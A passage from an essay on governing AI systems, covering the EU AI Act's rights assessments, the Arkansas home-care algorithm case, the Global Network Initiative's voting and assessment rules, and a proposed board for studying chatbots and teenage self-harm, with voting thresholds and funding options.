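Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, and what they will do if it does, and send the results to a national authority.

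The duty begins on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted most organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. The final Act only suggests this, in its non-binding introductory text. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, but the Act does not require employers to consider the response.

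#### Environmental law in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act has required US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects since 1970. An agency that plans a full study must ask the public for comments on the project's likely effects and on alternatives. For more than four decades, White House rules also required agencies to publish a draft, invite comments on it and respond to them. The White House withdrew those rules in 2025, and agencies now set more of their own procedures, so the public may get no chance to comment on some drafts.

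People can sue an agency that leaves something important out of its study, and the threat of a lawsuit has often led agencies to study a problem more carefully or move a project. But the law does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies' decisions about what to study.

#### A consultation that never happened

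An Arkansas case shows how a legal duty can help people affected by an algorithm. In 2016 the state began using one to set home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many lost hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed, and officials could not explain why. One person who depended on the care wrote to the state asking it to switch the algorithm off and let nurses decide again.

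Legal aid lawyers sued and discovered mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the software because the state had not given the public proper notice before changing the rules. Affected people had not taken part in any assessment, and many went without care for nearly three years. But the duty to consult gave them grounds to stop the algorithm, and the residents of San José and the students who tested Zenith had no such grounds.

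### Cost, delay and the people who turn up

Organisations often object that participation costs too much. If a city used the toolkit with five community groups, each bringing 15 people to two 90-minute sessions, paying participants $30 an hour would cost $6,750. A $1,000 fee for each group and $3,000 for interpreters and childcare would bring the total to $14,750, about 6% of the $260,000 grant San José received for the second phase of its camera project. Staff time would add a good deal, and a small charity such as Kwanele would find the cost much harder to bear. It therefore makes sense to spend the money on systems that affect housing, jobs, care or safety, and not on software that sorts a department's email.

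Delay is a stronger objection, because people who would benefit from a good system also have to wait. Almost all the lab's pilots took far longer than it expected. One partner changed its product 20 minutes before the first workshop, and some of the staff the lab worked with lost their jobs during the pilots. Full studies under US environmental law averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018.

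Young and Kneese argue that a slower timetable can be valuable because it gives staff time to think and to change the plan. That is true of San José's cameras, which nobody needed urgently, but less true of a tool that might help a survivor who needs help immediately. Affected people do not always want to slow things down. The AIDS activists wanted drugs sooner than the more cautious researchers did. Organisers could also limit the delay by setting a deadline for comments and keeping a trained, paid panel ready to assess new versions.

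Critics also point out that volunteers are unrepresentative, as were the media studies students who tested Zenith. How much this matters depends on the question. A group does not have to be representative to notice that an abuser might read a survivor's phone, because only one participant needs to think of it. If one user in ten would notice a problem, a group of 27 chosen at random has a 94% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁷). If only one in 100 would notice it, the chance is 24%. Volunteers from one charity's network will do worse than a random group on problems that its clients rarely meet, such as those of rural survivors. Finding out how common a problem is or what most people want takes a survey, not a workshop, so organisers who report that "the community" supports a system after meeting 27 people are claiming too much.

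The burden is heaviest for the few organisations that everyone invites. If a city assessed 20 systems a year, a disability group that attended the introductory session once and a discussion of each system would spend about 31 hours in meetings, not counting reading. The county, the school district and several companies may want its advice too. Payment helps, but a group with three employees cannot easily hire a fourth on irregular fees. Agencies could share their results, so that a group does not have to explain the risks of the same camera system to each city. They could also offer something in return. In one of the lab's projects, city residents wanted workshops on how to use AI themselves, not just a request to evaluate a system for the city.

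## How should seats, money and decisions be divided?

Disability groups that advise cities on AI systems usually have no vote on them. A seat on a governing board could give them a say, depending on how many seats the others have, how many votes a decision needs and who pays. One example from the technology industry is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a non-profit operating since 2008 whose board includes companies, human rights groups, academics and investors.

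### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deals with what a company should do when a government orders it to hand over a user's data, remove posts or cut off a network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2013), a US digital rights group that helped to found GNI, recalled that human rights groups hardly trusted internet companies in 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, who was convicted, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. GNI started in 2008 with a set of principles on privacy and free expression, and had grown to 125 members by the end of 2025, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Governments cannot join, which makes sense because they issue the orders that companies need help with.

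#### Seats and votes

The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* provides for up to 13 board votes: six for companies, three for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), two for academics, one for investors and one for an independent chair. Each group picks its own representatives. According to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*, Google, Meta, Nokia, Orange, Verizon and Yahoo held the company seats in 2024.

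The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. A simple majority is enough to pass a budget or admit a member. Larger decisions, such as ruling on whether a company complies with the principles, need two-thirds of the board, which is nine votes, and at least half of each group. Under the second condition, any four companies, any two NGOs, both academics, or the single investor can block a larger decision. The investor alone could therefore stop a change to the principles that the other 12 members wanted.

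This rule also makes it hard to discipline a company. GNI can place a company on "special review" if it does not comply or has failed to fix earlier problems, but that takes the same kind of vote. Even if the company steps aside, three of the other five can block the review. But the companies cannot clear a fellow company if two NGOs object.

#### How GNI checks a company

A company that joins the Global Network Initiative first reports on itself. An outside assessor then examines it every two to three years, according to the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

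1. The company chooses an assessor from a list that GNI has approved, 13 in the current round, and negotiates the fee.
2. Members that are not companies suggest cases to examine, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. The company and the assessor then agree on about eight. If they leave out a suggested case, the assessor must explain why in the report.
3. The company can write most of the first draft. The assessor checks it and is responsible for the final text.
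4. The company has two chances to correct errors and take out confidential material.
5. A randomly chosen group of trained members reads the report, questions the company and the assessor, and makes a first judgement. The board makes the final one.

The assessor must state in the report whether the company provided enough information. This rule is useful because it at least lets the other members know when a company withholds documents. But GNI judges only whether a company is making a good-faith effort that improves over time, so a company with sound procedures could pass even after handing over data that put someone in prison.

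Until 2024, only board members could read the assessment reports. Members who complete the training and accept the confidentiality rules can now take part in the reviews. The public gets only the board's verdict, a summary from which the company can remove non-public information, and the company's own account in whatever format it chooses. Members are not allowed to reveal even that a confidential discussion took place.

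In its first round of assessments, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all complied, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. An outsider could not tell whether all three had behaved well or the test was easy. GNI's recommendations are more informative. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) names six companies that completed assessments in 2025. GNI advised Zoom to put a senior person in charge of human rights, and MTN, an African telecoms company, to simplify its rule book for local staff.

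GNI published those recommendations in November 2026. Under the toolkit's schedule, companies being assessed for the first time reported on the period up to June 2024, more than two years earlier. That delay is too long for assessing chatbots. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, summarises a discussion among GNI's members about AI agents, which gain memory and access to new tools after release. One speaker, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argued that companies have to keep looking for risks as long as an agent is in use.

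#### Resignations and criticisms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had shown how much data US intelligence agencies obtained from internet companies. The law barred the companies from discussing the secret orders they received, even with their partners in GNI, and a different split of seats would not have changed that. The foundation concluded that no audit, however independent, would find what the companies were legally required to hide, and that it could no longer sign joint statements about their products. It still credited GNI with making companies more careful.

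In February 2016 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also left, because it objected to the terms on which GNI was admitting seven telecoms companies. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it complained that the board had retreated from checking whether companies complied, that the members had no shared vision, and that a budget of under $1 million was far too small. Human Rights in China, a founding member, resigned that July. In its statement (HRIC, 2016), it praised GNI's past work but said it would put its energy into other ways of dealing with Chinese pressure on companies.

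GNI's scope is also narrow. *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the assessments cover government demands for censorship and surveillance, but not how companies moderate content or use customers' data for their own purposes. The assessments would not cover a chatbot that harmed teenagers without any government's involvement. People who complain to GNI about a company also have little power. Under the charter, GNI forwards their complaints to the company until GNI has set up its own procedure.

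The newest company member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) will be a test of whether joining improves a company's conduct or only its reputation. GNI's *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (2026) announces the admission of the former Sandvine, which makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic. In 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine for several months because Egypt had used its products for censorship. The company has since changed owners and promised to concentrate on democracies. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter lists Procera, which merged with Sandvine in 2017, among GNI's members in 2013, so an earlier connection with GNI did not prevent the products' use for censorship.

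Companies and their critics have shared a board, and a good deal of confidential information, at GNI for 18 years. It is much harder to know whether users are safer as a result, because nobody has compared GNI's members with similar companies that never joined.

### A board for the teenager question

Suppose a country wants to find out whether chatbots increase self-harm among teenagers, which may require records on 3.3 million of them. It sets up a partnership with a 12-seat board, with three seats each for government, companies, affected people and scientists.

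The government could send its health ministry, statistics office and consumer regulator. The companies whose chatbots teenagers use most would choose three representatives and rotate them. The seats for affected people might go to the parent of a teenager who came to harm, a young adult whom a chatbot helped through a bad year, and someone chosen by a panel of teenagers. The scientists should be people who have taken no money from a chatbot company in the past five years.

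Lawsuits complicate the choice of board members. Florida and eight other US states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to young users, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026). Banning litigants from the board would exclude some of the most important companies and some of the families who know most about the problem. It would be better to let litigants sit on the board but give no board member access to individual records or unpublished results.

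#### What each voting rule allows

If a proposal needs a certain number of votes out of 12, blocking it takes 13 minus that number. The last column of the table shows how often three united companies could block a proposal if each of the other nine members had a one-in-five chance of siding with them, a figure invented for illustration.

| Votes needed | Seats that can block | Smallest alliance that can pass a proposal | Chance that the companies can block |
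|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | Two groups and one more member | 26% |
| 8 | 5 | Two groups and two more members | 56% |
| 9 | 4 | Three groups | 87% |
| 10 | 3 | Three groups and one more member | 100% |
| 12 (consensus) | 1 | Everyone | 100% |

If a decision needs seven votes, the government and companies can together block any proposal, and they need only one more vote to pass one. This is a risk in a country whose government wants to attract AI companies. With eight, five members can block, so the companies need two votes from other groups to do so. With nine, no two groups can force a decision on the others, but one group can block with a single vote from another. Under consensus, a single company could block any decision.

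The percentages assume that members decide independently, which they would not. But a higher threshold gives every group the same additional power to block decisions, and that power mostly helps whoever wants nothing to happen. When the board chooses questions, this could be a company that fears a study, and when it considers releasing data, a parent who wants to keep teenagers' conversations private. The threshold should therefore differ for each kind of decision.

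Copying GNI's rule that half of each group must agree would be a mistake here. With only three companies in their group, at least two would have to agree, so any two could block a proposal even if everyone else supported it.

GNI bases its voting thresholds on all the seats, not only the members present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If two affected members missed a meeting where a proposal needed nine votes, two opponents could block it instead of four. Affected members will probably miss the most meetings, so each should have a paid substitute. The board should also vote only when at least two members of each group are present. GNI has a similar rule, which requires half of each group.

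#### Which decisions need which rule

Seven votes should be enough to approve a question, because a study that some members dislike does little harm if its methods are good. But government and companies could still combine their six votes to keep questions about self-harm off the list. To prevent this, each group should be able to add one question every two years without a vote, within a fixed budget. Companies might use this right to ask whether chatbots prevent self-harm, which is a reasonable thing to study.

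Once a series has begun, changing a definition, such as what counts as a harmful conversation, should require nine votes so that results stay comparable from year to year. Any new use of teenagers' records should also require nine votes, including two from affected members. This gives affected people a veto that the companies do not have, which seems fair because the conversations are about their lives.

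The partnership should publish every study on a fixed date, for example 90 days after the reviewers finish, without a board vote on whether to publish. If publication needed seven votes, companies and government could together block a result, and if it needed nine, the companies could do so with one other member's support. Members could vote only to delay publication by up to 30 days, and only to protect someone's privacy or safety, for example if a draft describes a suicide method in too much detail. A delay would need ten votes, so any one group could block it.

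There are other matters on which the board should have no vote:

- which research team wins a contract, which a separate scientific committee should decide, as at the Health Effects Institute
- what a study concludes, or what the reviewers write about it
- whether researchers may warn health authorities of an urgent danger
- whether a member who disagrees may say so in public

Letting board members disclose votes would deliberately break with GNI's secrecy. A parent on the board should be able to tell a reporter that the companies voted against a question. Companies would probably speak less freely in meetings, and some might refuse to join. The board could still protect trade secrets while disclosing how its members voted.

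| Decision | GNI's company assessments | Proposed partnership on chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | GNI's standard list, and cases that the company and assessor agree on | One from each group, and others by seven votes |
| Money | Companies pay their assessors and annual dues; foundations and governments give grants | Five-year contracts at first, then a levy |
| Data | The company, which can withhold confidential material | Companies and health services; the statistics office links the records and releases only totals |
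| Method | GNI's toolkit | The scientists who run the study; nine votes to change a definition |
| Review | A group of members, then the board | Outside reviewers who did not choose the study |
| Publication | GNI publishes a verdict and summary; the company can remove non-public information | Everything, on a fixed date |
| Action | The board can recommend changes, start a special review or expel a company | Companies and agencies must reply in public within 60 days; regulators keep all their powers |

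The last row is the weakest part of the design, because a company could reply that it disagrees and do nothing more. But a board in which companies hold a quarter of the votes should not have the power to punish them, and a regulator on the board would have to remain free to act without the board's approval.

### Three ways to pay

Funding terms can undermine a good voting rule. If the companies supplied half the budget and could stop at any time, they could often block a study without six votes by hinting that they might leave.

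Suppose the partnership costs $20 million a year for five years. That is only about $6 a year for each of the 3.3 million teenagers, so the researchers would have to use existing records instead of recruiting people one by one. Under the first two arrangements in the table, the government pays $10 million a year and four companies pay $2.5 million each. Under a statutory levy, a charge imposed by law, the companies pay the full $20 million.

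| | One company stops after year two | All four companies stop after year two | Who can still end the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gifts | Loses $7.5 million over three years | Loses $30 million, half of the remaining budget | Large sponsors, at the next payment |
| Five-year contracts, paid in advance | Loses nothing until year six | Loses nothing until year six, then $10 million a year | Sponsors, when the contracts end |
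| Statutory levy | Loses nothing unless the company leaves the market | Loses nothing unless the companies leave the market | The legislature |

Yearly gifts are the easiest to arrange, and they let a sponsor leave a partnership that wastes its money. They suit workshops and pilot studies but not a study that follows teenagers for years, because the partnership could lose its money just as the first results arrive.

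GNI shows how tight such budgets can be. It had revenue of about $1.3 million in 2024, spent slightly more, and held reserves worth about 13 months of spending. A four-year project with US government money ended that year. GNI also began to charge companies for organising consultations with human rights groups. The consultations may be useful, but GNI could come to depend on fees from companies it is supposed to assess.

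Five-year contracts remove most of the threat that companies will withdraw their money, provided they pay the whole sum into a separate account at the start. Each company would owe $12.5 million, which the largest could easily afford. A company that disliked the results could still decline to renew, but staggering the contracts would limit that risk to one company's share in any year. The government's half is harder to secure, because a new government may cancel grants, as the Health Effects Institute's loss of federal money suggests.

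A levy separates what a company pays from its say in decisions. If chatbot companies together earned $40 billion a year in the country, a 0.05% levy would raise $20 million. If a company with a quarter of those earnings left, the government could still raise $20 million by increasing the rate to about 0.067%. Companies could not buy goodwill with donations or save money by withholding them.

Betting companies in Britain used to support gambling research and treatment through donations, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Since April 2025 the law has required them to pay a levy, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year.

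The main objections to a levy are that it takes years to pass and that a finance ministry may spend the money on something else. Small companies would also need an exemption. The law should send the money straight to the partnership and fix the rate for several years, though a later legislature could still repeal the law. Five-year contracts are the best way to begin, but a levy is better once a country can pass one.

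### The case against partnerships

The broadest criticism of such arrangements is *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School. The report covers 40 "multi-stakeholder initiatives", in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments set standards for business. It concludes that they failed to protect people effectively from human rights abuses by companies, and calls for more regulation.

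Some of the initiatives accepted part of the criticism. One of the 40 was the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities that works on labour conditions. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives, report response* (2020) welcomes the study but cautions that the label covers many kinds of organisation. That is a fair point, and it matters here because a partnership that measures harm has an easier task than one that promises to prevent it. But a study can also give a government an excuse to wait, as the cigarette companies' research did, so regulators should be able to act on the evidence they have while the partnership is still working.

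#### Public bodies with no company seats

The best argument for leaving companies off the board is that nobody should help govern an investigation of their own product. A public body with legal powers can demand records and punish a refusal, so it does not have to offer companies votes in return for data. It can also answer to an elected legislature.

The usual argument for giving companies seats is that officials do not know what to ask for, a problem that the academics who worked with Meta also had. A law can force a company to hand over a file, but it is harder to force its engineers to mention a better one. This is a reason to question companies but not to give them seats, because they could explain their records without having a vote.

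Governments have conflicts of interest too. The British privacy group Privacy International argues in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) that governments are becoming the customers and business partners of AI companies, and compares this with their past support for oil, tobacco and coal. The British government, for example, has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on using AI in public services. A health ministry that had put a chatbot on its own helpline might not want to find that chatbots harm teenagers. Scientists and affected people would therefore need seats even if companies had none.

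How seats and votes should be divided depends mainly on whether the law can compel companies to share their data. Where it can, company votes are hard to justify, and a board of nine would work well. Five votes would decide ordinary questions, so the government, with three votes, would need two allies to pass or block a proposal. Where the law can't compel sharing, companies may not provide any data unless they get seats. The partnership's founding agreement could end those seats once a disclosure law takes effect.

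#### Voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point out that it starts sooner and can work across borders. GNI works in countries where the government itself threatens users and where a legal power to demand teenagers' conversations would be dangerous. Voluntary work can also prepare companies for later laws. GNI reports that Google added the risk assessments required by the EU's Digital Services Act to procedures that GNI's principles had already influenced.

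Caio Machado, a Harvard researcher interviewed by CIVICUS Lens, argues against relying on companies' voluntary commitments. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account months earlier over her conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. It has since pledged to change its rules on when to report users. Machado objects that the company could change the rules again, that the pledge does not apply to its competitors, and that no independent body can review its decisions. OpenAI reported referring more than 200 cases to police in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure does not show how many threats the company missed or how many users it wrongly reported.

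Machado does not want companies to report everything, because people also discuss violence when they are afraid or writing fiction. Self-harm calls for the same caution, because teenagers may stop confiding in anyone if they think a chatbot will report them. A law should therefore require companies to give researchers totals and protected access, but should not require them to report every sad conversation to the police.

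Voluntary cooperation is a sensible way to test definitions and data formats for a year or two, but it is a poor basis for a study whose results might cause a company to lose a large part of its business.

#### Assessments run by unions and communities

According to its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity turned after its study to promoting businesses in which workers and communities share control. People who take a similar view of AI would rather run their own assessments than accept a quarter of the seats on someone else's board. They would choose the questions, keep the data and decide what to publish. Families who refuse to talk to company-funded researchers might talk to them.

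Florida's tomato pickers show that this can work. Through the Fair Food Program, their organisation signed binding agreements with large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart. Workers helped write the rules, a separate council inspects the farms and takes complaints, and the buyers must stop buying from farms that break the most serious rules. The programme relies on those buyers for enforcement, and teenagers have no comparable backers. School districts could play a similar role by refusing to buy chatbots that fail a community's assessment.

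The main weakness of support groups such as the Human Line Project is access to data. They can collect reports of harm, but not the usage data needed to calculate the rate of harm. The law can narrow this gap. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court ordered Uber and the taxi company Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them, after drivers and their union sued. Teenagers in the EU can similarly ask for copies of their own conversations and pass them to a group they trust, but those who do will not be typical.

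Community assessments could still find harms for the partnership to measure, so the board could set aside a tenth of its budget for assessments that unions, youth groups and patient groups run themselves. The board would have no power to approve the questions or edit the results. The set-aside would be $2 million a year, which would match all of OpenAI's grant programme on mental health. Some families would turn the money down if it came from companies, so the partnership should pay for these assessments out of the government's share.
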